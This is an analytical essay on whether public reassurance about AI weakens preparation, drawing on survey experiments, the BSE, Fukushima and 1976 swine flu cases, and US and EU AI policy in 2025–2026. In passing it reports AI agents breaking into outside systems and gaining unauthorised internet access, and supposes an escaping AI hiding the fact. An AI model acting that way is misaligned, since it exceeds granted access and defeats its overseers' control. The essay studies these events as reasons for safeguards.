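The most important result here, the fall of 4.2 in support for regulation after positive messages, was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Its p-value was 0.069, which means that a fall at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if positive messages had no effect. This is from a one-sided test, which counts only a fall as evidence. The test is legitimate because the researchers registered their prediction in advance, but an ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.14. The rise of 5.4 after negative messages was significant in the one-sided test but would narrowly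 miss significance in a two-sided one.

Positive texts from journalists reduced support for regulation by 6.0 points, a statistically significant effect. This is weak evidence, however, because the overall result was not statistically significant and the messenger made almost no difference to any other outcome.

Even if both changes are real, they are small. The group that read nothing averaged 42, so people who read the positive text still favoured regulation. Their beliefs about AI and the environment changed about five times as much as their views on regulation. We can't tell from these results how people would react to reassurance about job losses or an AI takeover.

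An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang comes closer to Morris's worry about time. In March 2024 they divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read an expert forecast that AI capable of replacing workers in a wide range of professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth read no date. According to UC Merced's abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), earlier dates generally didn't increase concern about job loss or increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about technological unemployment but didn't change which policies they supported.

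Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing a job. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the researchers, Menon and Zhang, suggest people may have found it more credible than a prediction of imminent disruption. If so, someone who wants the public to take AI seriously might do better to predict slower change. This result is evidence against the idea that people relax when they hear that AI's effects will take decades. But everyone who read a forecast was told that AI would eventually replace many workers, so the study didn't test the message that it wouldn't.

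Zhang's *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) describes three experiments in which making people more aware of workplace automation didn't increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

One possible explanation is that the risk feels remote whatever date people read. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make two other risks feel closer, cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites. Participants worked with an AI system to write a story about how the event would affect their own lives. Compared with reading a story written by experts, this made both risks feel closer by similar amounts, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. But attitudes to policy moved by only 0.16 standard deviations for science funding, compared with 0.54 for satellites. The effect of making a danger vivid on what people want done about it can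 therefore vary widely between risks.

The researchers had expected this difference because satellite security is less politically divisive. The method also tended to work better on people who knew little about the subject. If AI follows the same pattern, messages about it will probably lose influence as people learn more about it and political parties take sides. In 2024 such messages could still influence many people, since only 24% of Battiston's control group knew that language models work by prediction.

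In June, Bottan and Preuss (2026, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*) registered an experiment on a more familiar kind of reassurance. They planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos, about how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated topic, and then measure their support for regulating AI. The productivity video is close to what Altman and Amodei were saying in the spring, so the result would be direct evidence on whether such statements reduce demand for safeguards.

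### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Alarm might also reduce preparation if it distracts people from harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in 2024. Different groups read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read no headlines.

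Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people thought more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was a possible sign of distraction, but it just missed significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was slightly higher, by an amount chance could easily produce.

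This is fairly good evidence that reading about one danger doesn't make people care less about another. It can't show whether legislatures with little time or foundations with fixed budgets neglect one danger for the other.

More recent evidence confirms that a strong text can change people's views in one sitting. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people articles about severe dangers from AI, and their views changed substantially. Another 718 people read neutral explanations, some of which described AI in human terms, but this wording made no substantial difference. A text's claims about AI seem to matter more than whether it describes AI as thinking.

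People can change their views without acting on them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found little strong evidence that warnings of extinction increased interest in regulation. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. They work for organisations that try to influence public opinion and policy, so they have good reason to find out which messages work. Their advice may suit campaigns about jobs better than campaigns about loss of control, which need people to care about a less familiar danger.

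### Legislators and institutions

Almost two thirds of the people in Battiston's survey who were given nothing to read already wanted politicians to intervene. Yet the researchers found that parties barely mentioned AI and automation in their platforms or social media posts. When politicians are doing much less than voters want, shifting voters' views by a few points may not change policy.

Experiments on politicians are rare. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one from late 2021, in which Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to send emails about AI to all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information, and a control group received only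 basic facts about the think tank. Stories increased engagement by 30% compared with the control emails, at least as much as expert information did. Emails about social and ethical effects drew as much engagement as those about the economy and competition with China.

Engagement meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. The experiment didn't measure votes, and none of the emails told legislators that there was little to worry about. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT was released, when an email about AI was more novel. Legislators from states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to engage, so emails may have less effect now that more states have passed such laws.

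Research on other subjects suggests that legislators may not react to messages as the public does. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories meant to win support for childcare policies could reduce it among state legislators. The political scientist Adam Zelizer privately briefed about 75 members of a state legislature on real bills, which went further than measuring attitudes. According to a Niskanen Center interview with Zelizer, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues. A reassuring briefing could therefore influence many votes by persuading only a few legislators, an effect that an opinion survey would miss.

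Surveys also can't show whether a ministry hires enough inspectors, whether a regulator enforces its rules or whether a company delays a product. Those decisions depend on budgets, law, careers and a small number of people. Investigators with access to documents and witnesses can sometimes reconstruct them after a disaster. But their findings are a biased sample, because reassurances that turn out to be right don't lead to public inquiries. The findings can show how reassurance weakens preparation, but not how often it does so.

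### BSE and the campaign of reassurance

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that British vets identified in cattle in 1986. It spread through feed made partly from the remains of infected animals. In 1989 a working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood concluded that the risk to people was remote, but added that if this was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". Ministers then told the public that beef was safe. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

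In March 1996 the UK government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form of the disease has since killed 178 people there.

The official inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, concluded in October 2000 that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake". It found that the government had not lied, and that ministers and officials believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an overreaction. It did not find that the agriculture ministry had a policy of favouring farmers over consumers.

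Reassurance did not stop the government from introducing safeguards. It banned the feed in July 1988, and in November 1989 it banned the cattle organs most likely to carry the disease, including the brain and spinal cord, from human food. But according to the inquiry, many of the people carrying out these measures believed that BSE was no threat to human life, and this made them less rigorous. A slaughterhouse worker who has heard that beef is safe anyway has little reason to remove every piece of spinal cord, and an inspector has little reason to check. In 1995 government vets found carcasses that had passed inspection with spinal cord still attached.

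The inquiry also described how the working party's caveat got lost. For years, people cited its report as if it had scientifically established that the risk was remote, though it was a provisional opinion based on very little evidence. AI forecasts could easily lose their caveats in the same way. A minister looking for a reassuring number will probably quote Acemoglu's 0.66% and leave out his caveat about a complete transformation of the economy.

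People who caught the human form of BSE had no symptoms for years, so the absence of human cases in 1990 was poor evidence that beef was safe. Stable employment figures in 2026 are similarly poor evidence about how AI will affect employment in 2030.

The comparison is weaker on who gives the reassurance. In 1990 the British government was the main source of official information about beef, whereas anyone following AI hears warnings from the companies that make it, so a single campaign of reassurance about AI would probably have less influence. The case is most useful for safeguards that depend on many people doing tedious work properly, such as monitoring AI agents or restricting access to model weights. We can't estimate from it how many lives franker communication would have saved, because many of the victims were probably infected before the 1989 ban.

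### Fukushima and the cost of admitting a risk

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off Japan's coast caused a tsunami that was 14 to 15 metres high when it reached the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. The plant's defences were designed for a height of about six metres. The water disabled most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

In 2008 engineers at TEPCO calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the company's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Managers asked an engineering society to study the method behind the calculation and did not build new defences in the meantime. The commission that Japan's parliament set up concluded in July 2012 that the 2011 accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". In 2015 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote that a major factor was the widespread assumption in Japan that such an accident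 was "simply unthinkable".

TEPCO gave the clearest account of how that assumption prevented preparation. In October 2012, its reform task force admitted that the company had been afraid to add protection against severe accidents because doing so might make residents think the existing plants were unsafe, strengthen the anti-nuclear movement and help people suing the company. It had also worried about having to shut plants down until the work was finished.

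The reasoning went roughly like this:

1. The company assures residents that a severe accident cannot happen.
2. Its engineers identify a measure that would make one less likely or less harmful.
3. Installing the measure would imply that an accident can happen after all, which contradicts the assurance.
4. The company therefore delays the measure or decides that it is unnecessary.

The more strongly a company has assured the public that its plants are safe, the more embarrassing it is to make them safer later, because the improvement implies that the assurance was wrong. A company that had described its plants as very safe but never perfect could have raised a sea wall without contradicting itself.

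Regulators behaved similarly. In the early 1990s, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power. According to the parliamentary commission, it asked the operators to write the explanation of why this was unnecessary. In 2006 the nuclear safety agency resisted a plan to bring evacuation zones into line with international guidance, partly because the change might worry residents. After the Fukushima accident, many people had to move several times. More than 2,000 people in the prefecture died from the effects of evacuation and displacement, far more than radiation is known to have killed.

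Reassurance wasn't the only cause of the poor preparation at Fukushima. Sea walls are expensive, and the regulators were too close to the industry. Japan's faith in nuclear safety made poor preparation easier to defend, but not inevitable. The owner of the Onagawa plant worked in the same country, under the same regulators, and built its plant almost 15 metres above the sea. Largely because of that height, Onagawa shut down safely even though it was nearer than Fukushima to the earthquake's centre.

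Unlike TEPCO, the leading AI companies currently say openly that their products could be catastrophic. A company that has told investors about existential risks can add a safeguard without contradicting itself.

Reassurances about specific risks are more likely to reduce preparation than general claims that AI's effects will be modest. A developer that has told customers its agents cannot escape a test environment has a reason to play down the first escape. A government that has dismissed the idea of losing control of AI would find it hard to ask for an emergency plan for it.

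TEPCO's fear of lawsuits is also relevant because Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it can also discourage visible improvements if courts treat them as admissions of fault. US federal courts partly avoid this by generally barring plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence. The rule doesn't cover safeguards a company considered and rejected before the accident, so internal warnings can still become evidence.

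### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

Alarm can also lead to bad preparation. In February 1976 a young soldier at Fort Dix, in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate every American. The virus never spread beyond the base. Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people. The government stopped it in December because some of them had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary but can be fatal. Later estimates put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 cases in total.

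The incoming health secretary asked Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg of Harvard to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they criticised the experts for being too confident in theories based on thin evidence, and the government for deciding more than it had to in March. The government had to order the vaccine then to have any by the autumn, but it could have waited to decide whether to inject it. A member of its advisory committee had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until the virus reappeared. Others replied that flu might spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people. The government set no point at which it would reconsider, so the programme went ahead although no further outbreak had occurred by the autumn.

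Preparing for the pandemic may have been right even though it never came. Suppose there had been a 2% chance of a pandemic that would kill 500,000 Americans, and vaccination would have saved half of them. The programme would have saved 5,000 lives on average. A stockpile could have kept much of that benefit without exposing anyone to the vaccine's side effects before there was a reason to vaccinate.

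The equivalent for AI would be to build the capacity to test models, inspect data centres and halt a project, while leaving the decision to halt one until later. This would answer the objection of some economists who refused to sign "We Must Act Now", since it commits nobody to a particular policy. But the argument about speed is harder to dismiss for AI than it was for flu, because doctors could have seen a second outbreak, whereas an AI system that was escaping control might hide the fact. This capacity would be useful only if somebody had decided in advance what evidence would justify using it, and had a way of getting that evidence.

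### What false tornado alarms do

People who warn about AI may worry that if nothing happens, nobody will believe the next warning. Tornado warnings are a good place to look for this effect, because about three quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of recent warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher. This suggests that people had stopped taking shelter, though the data covered deaths and injuries and didn't record what people did.

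Surveys disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to protect themselves. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, though their impressions of how common false alarms were had little to do with the real rate. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's false alarms and whether people took action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. False alarms probably reduce protective action in some places, but not reliably.

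It is also hard to apply to AI. People in Oklahoma may hear many tornado warnings from one agency and can find out the next morning whether each was right. Warnings about AI come from many speakers and often lack a date or place. A failed prediction such as Hinton's about radiologists could make people trust Hinton less, but there is little reason to expect it to have the same effect as repeated false warnings from one agency.

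Reassurance that turns out to be wrong also reduces trust. Ripberger and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people trusted the weather service less if they thought it often missed tornadoes or often gave false alarms. The 1996 announcement about BSE revealed a similar failure to warn, and the Phillips inquiry found that the public felt betrayed.

Whatever happens, an agency risks less if it gives a probability and says what it is doing in case the less likely outcome occurs. It can tell people that a disaster is unlikely and still ask for money to prepare for one. The balanced statement in Battiston's experiment included uncertainty and made voters more likely to want politicians to act, which is modest evidence that they would accept this approach.

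## What governments and AI companies did, 2025 to 2026

Nobody has held an inquiry into AI policy like those into BSE and Fukushima, whose investigators could question officials and read their files. The public record consists mostly of orders, speeches and news reports, but it is good enough to compare what officials said about AI's dangers with what they did and the reasons they gave.

### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

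On August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sacks, a technology investor, was then President Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In the post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints, he said the doomers had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave its rivals far behind. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar abilities and companies kept overtaking one another. He expected this competition to prevent any single system or company from taking control. He also wrote that AI models could not set their own goals, and that predictions of huge job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

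Sriram Krishnan, the White House official who thought events had disproved the idea of imminent AGI, also called it a harmful distraction.

Sacks was right that the leading companies were close together, closer than *AI 2027* had predicted. But that scenario put the rapid takeoff in 2027, so its absence in August 2025 was hardly evidence against it. Competition also doesn't make accidents less likely, even though it makes a monopoly less likely. If five companies have similar models, any of them can lose control of one. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face less than a year later were pursuing a goal that nobody had given them.

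Sacks did not claim that AI's effects would be small. He praised the models' rapid improvement, and he added that the situation "could change".

### The reasons officials gave

If the Trump administration prepared less because it believed Sacks's argument, officials should sometimes have cited that argument when they made decisions.

| Date | Decision | Main reasons given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes the Biden administration's order on AI | It was holding back the industry |
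| December 2025 | Trump orders action against state AI laws | The race with rival countries, conflicting state rules, ideological bias |
| May 2026 | Trump postpones an order on testing AI models | The US lead over China |
| June 2026 | Trump signs the testing order | New national security concerns |
| June 2026 | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from two Anthropic models | National security |
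| September 2026 | Trump rejects calls for more regulation | The dangers are a "hoax", and limits would help China |

It was only in September 2026 that Trump justified a decision by saying that the danger wasn't real. The administration's general direction can't have come from Sacks's post either, because Trump had revoked Biden's order more than six months before the post, and the administration had published its AI Action Plan, which removed many rules on AI, on July 23, 2025.

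Any influence the post had is most likely to show in the December order, which came only four months later and gave Sacks's office a part in choosing which state laws to challenge. The order told the attorney general to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump argued that the United States was in "the earliest days of this technological revolution" and had to win it. This is what Morris calls hype, and someone who expected AI to have little effect would have no reason to care who won.

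The order promises to protect children, copyright and communities, but it doesn't mention AI systems escaping control or helping to make weapons. The text alone doesn't show whether its drafters dismissed those dangers or thought them irrelevant to a dispute about state laws.

Sacks made a similar argument at Davos in January 2026. He said that a "fit of pessimism" could lead the states to pass 1,200 different AI laws and cost the country the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*).

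Krishnan's view may have mattered more for exports. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. Expecting AGI within a few years would have been a strong reason to refuse, so believing it was far off made the sale easier to defend. But Trump justified the sale on grounds of national security, American jobs and the US lead in AI, and did not mention when AGI might arrive.

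### From testing to an export ban

US policy changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced a model called Mythos. Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Officials then drafted an order under which AI companies could volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the idea.

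Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but postponed it that day, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead over China. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied him by phone. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, reportedly feared that voluntary testing would work like a licensing system and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Scheduling may also have been a factor, as some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony.

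The lobbying is the clearest sign of anyone delaying a specific safeguard, but the lobbyists reportedly argued about the cost of regulation, not the weakness of AI. The delay was also short, and Trump signed the order 12 days later, on June 2. The shorter testing period was a more lasting change. It fell from 90 days to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some people in the industry had wanted 14.

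The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up the following process:

1. Government agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
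4. The government and the developers choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The order also gave officials 30 days to create a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. These measures prepare for cyberattacks, but the order contains nothing about job losses or about models escaping their developers' control. It also rules out using the new process to create compulsory licensing. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models, since that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Biden's safety review, which Trump had abolished 17 months before, was compulsory, but the new process closely resembles it, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) points out.

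The government went much further on June 12, when the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). The government withdrew the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "a license is no longer required", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The restrictions were in effect a version of compulsory licensing, which Trump had ruled out in an order ten days before they were imposed.

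Officials would probably not have done this if they had thought AI was harmless. It is harder to judge how well founded their fears were, because the government had not published the directive when Just Security analysed it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The government also kept the details of the voluntary testing process confidential. In September, a group of advocates asked Trump to release those details in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

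### A "hoax" and then an accord

The strongest official reassurance came from Trump after the Hugging Face break-in, when Amodei, Altman and Musk were asking for more government oversight. On September 14 he wrote that AI taking over the world or destroying humanity "is a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI.

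Sacks had already been saying that a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" was spreading alarm about AI. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump had favoured faster AI development from the start. Trump now began taking the warnings as a personal attack.

Fifteen days later, Trump hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's new name for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the one-page document as making self-regulation the official response to a series of alarming failures. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the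 accord only "a start".

A task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter in October, as reported by Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On December 3 it agreed dates with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
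| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance |

The promises are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline before anyone had audited a model.

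The White House said that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The kind of access it wants to prevent closely matches what happened at Hugging Face. In the same statement, it reassured the public about a different risk, repeating the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography were not "an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

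### Europe's delay

The European Union also put off some of its preparation, but for different reasons. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to apply from August 2026. Under the proposal, the EU would wait until the technical standards for complying with those rules were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest. For AI in products such as medical devices, the latest date would be August 2028.

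The Commission explained that the standards were late and that some countries had not yet chosen the authorities to enforce the rules. It also wanted to cut costs for European companies to make them more competitive. Many of those companies had asked for a delay, which the Commission had publicly refused in July.

The European Commission wanted to delay protection against familiar harms, such as unfair hiring, but keep protection against catastrophe on schedule. Since August 2025, companies with the most powerful general-purpose models had been required to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the Commission did not propose to postpone that duty. It also did not argue that AI would matter less than people had thought. In May 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had said that officials used to expect AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but that it might do so the following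 year.

The European case shows that a government can delay safeguards even when it expects AI to be powerful. The long gap in US policy is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that reassurance about AI's effects caused it.

### What the companies did

Anthropic restricted Mythos before any government told it to, and OpenAI at first gave only approved partners access to GPT-5.5, which was nearly as capable. That same spring, Altman and Amodei began to sound more hopeful about jobs, but this evidently didn't stop either company from being careful about cyberattacks.

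OpenAI was less careful about its own tests. Basu cites a New York Times report that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems. Altman had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so the executives can't have dismissed the warnings because they thought AI was harmless. People who are alarmed about a danger in general can still neglect a particular safeguard, especially one that would slow them down.

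OpenAI changed its practices after things had gone wrong. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, the company described its new requirements:

- It trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and its strongest models keep testing whether the containment works.
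- A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- Staff have to make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a model is safe enough for its next use.
- A model has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

These measures are much more concrete than the promises in the White House accord. They are also close to the ordinary engineering that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and most would have been just as useful before July. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Delaying is somewhat costly to the company, which makes the statement fairly credible, although OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

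### Three explanations

Reassurance may have delayed preparation. In the almost ten months between Sacks's post and the June order, the federal government set up no new system for testing advanced models before release. Its existing testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, didn't necessarily have the classified information or the expertise in cyberattacks they needed, according to Kahn. In September Trump combined his claim of a hoax with a refusal to regulate. But the administration had opposed regulation before Sacks wrote his post, and would probably have continued to oppose it without the post. At most, reassurance helped to prolong an existing policy.

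Alternatively, officials may have used reassurance to defend what they already wanted. This fits the order of events better. Sacks opposed new rules in August 2025 because there had been no rapid takeoff, in January 2026 because of the race with China, and in May because voluntary tests might become compulsory, so his reasons changed much more than his conclusion. He still lobbied against the testing order after the release of Mythos, which was the kind of new evidence that might have changed his mind. This doesn't prove he was insincere, since people often have several honest reasons for the same view, and he had reportedly been willing to accept the order earlier that week.

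Incidents and new capabilities best explain when policy changed. Mythos led to the testing order within two months. The day before Trump signed it, the European Commission, whose leaders had never called AI's dangers a hoax, announced its own agreement to get access to Mythos. The model's abilities probably prompted both governments to act. OpenAI's new rules and the White House accord followed the break-in at Hugging Face, and Trump's dismissal of the danger delayed the accord by two weeks at most.

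But incidents don't explain why the US measures were so weak. The testing and the accord are both voluntary, as one would expect from an administration that disliked regulation but had to respond to events. Voluntary promises also let Trump avoid TEPCO's problem, because he didn't have to retract what he had said and could present the accord as proof that the industry could govern itself.

Public opinion probably mattered too. In a May poll of Republican voters, 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87% wanted it to be able to block dangerous ones. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published the poll, so its questions may have encouraged such answers. Still, more than 60 of Trump's supporters had just written to him to ask for similar measures. He signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections.

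On this evidence, the timing of US policy depended mostly on events, and its form mostly on a longstanding dislike of regulation. Reassuring claims about AI probably had a smaller effect, perhaps by making it easier to keep the measures voluntary. That judgement could change if internal documents became public. If a memo from late 2025 showed that officials refused to fund testing because they thought AGI was far away, that would be strong evidence that such claims did real damage. Other useful documents would include budget requests from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, earlier drafts of the June order and the Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic, and OpenAI's replies to the staff who warned its executives.

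## How to weigh an economic ceiling against growing capabilities

Suppose an official refuses to fund the testing of AI models because an economist has forecast that AI's effects will be small. If the tests are meant to catch a model that escapes its developer's control, the forecast is mostly irrelevant. The forecast is relevant if the official is worried about mass job losses, but the decision should allow for the possibility that it could be wrong.

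Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to do this. They were studying risks that scientists had judged extremely unlikely, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. An expert's calculation, they point out, gives the chance of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The overall chance is

The argument for an economic ceiling on AI's effects could be flawed, so an estimate of the chance of disaster has to cover both possibilities. The total is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound, plus the chance of disaster if it is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

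Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

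### How a model can fail

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was incomplete, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. They expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

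Acemoglu's estimate is easy to check for calculation errors, since it needs only a few multiplications. A theoretical error is more likely, because Hulten's theorem holds only for fairly small improvements. The most serious doubt is about what the model leaves out, such as new products and faster research. If these turn out to matter a great deal, the estimate will be much too low.

Trying different inputs doesn't remove this kind of doubt. Someone who raises the share of profitable tasks from 23% to 30% learns how much that number matters, but nothing about effects the formula leaves out. The MIT economist Robert Pindyck made the same complaint about climate change models, writing that "we don't even know the correct equations" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models*, 2018). A conditional forecast has the same weakness, because its condition can hold and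 the model can still be wrong.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an economic model gives a 1% chance that AI will severely disrupt the US economy within ten years, and you are 80% confident in the model. If the model is wrong, you think the chance is 25%. It isn't 100%, because a model can be wrong in harmless ways, for instance by underestimating how much people will enjoy new products. The overall chance is

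0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 25% = 0.8% + 5% = 5.8%.

About six sevenths of this comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

Suppose the disruption would cost $1 trillion, and a $3 billion programme would prevent a tenth of that loss. The programme would save $100 billion if the disruption happened and nothing if it didn't, so it is worth funding if the chance of disruption is above 3%. An official who relied on the model's 1% estimate would reject the programme, while one who allowed for model failure would accept it.

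| Change to the example | Chance of disruption | Average saving | Worth $3 billion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.8% | $5.8 billion | Yes |
| Model gives 0.1% instead of 1% | 5.1% | $5.1 billion | Yes |
| 95% confidence in the model | 2.2% | $2.2 billion | No |
| 50% confidence in the model | 13% | $13 billion | Yes |
| 5% chance of disruption if the model is wrong | 1.8% | $1.8 billion | No |
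| 50% chance of disruption if the model is wrong | 10.8% | $10.8 billion | Yes |

Making the model's own prediction ten times more reassuring hardly changes the result. The official's confidence in the model's assumptions matters far more, so an economist who wants to show that the programme is unnecessary would do better to test those assumptions. The table also shows that allowing for error doesn't always favour preparation.

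### What new capabilities change

Evidence about capabilities affects this calculation mainly by changing confidence in the model. Acemoglu's forecast depends on AI staying well short of general intelligence. Suppose some new result, such as the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, is twice as likely if that assumption is failing as if it is holding. The odds in favour of the model then fall from 4:1 to 2:1, so confidence in it falls from 80% to 67%. The chance of severe disruption rises from 5.8% to 9%.

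Calm employment figures should change the odds much less until about 2028, when the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues begin to differ clearly.

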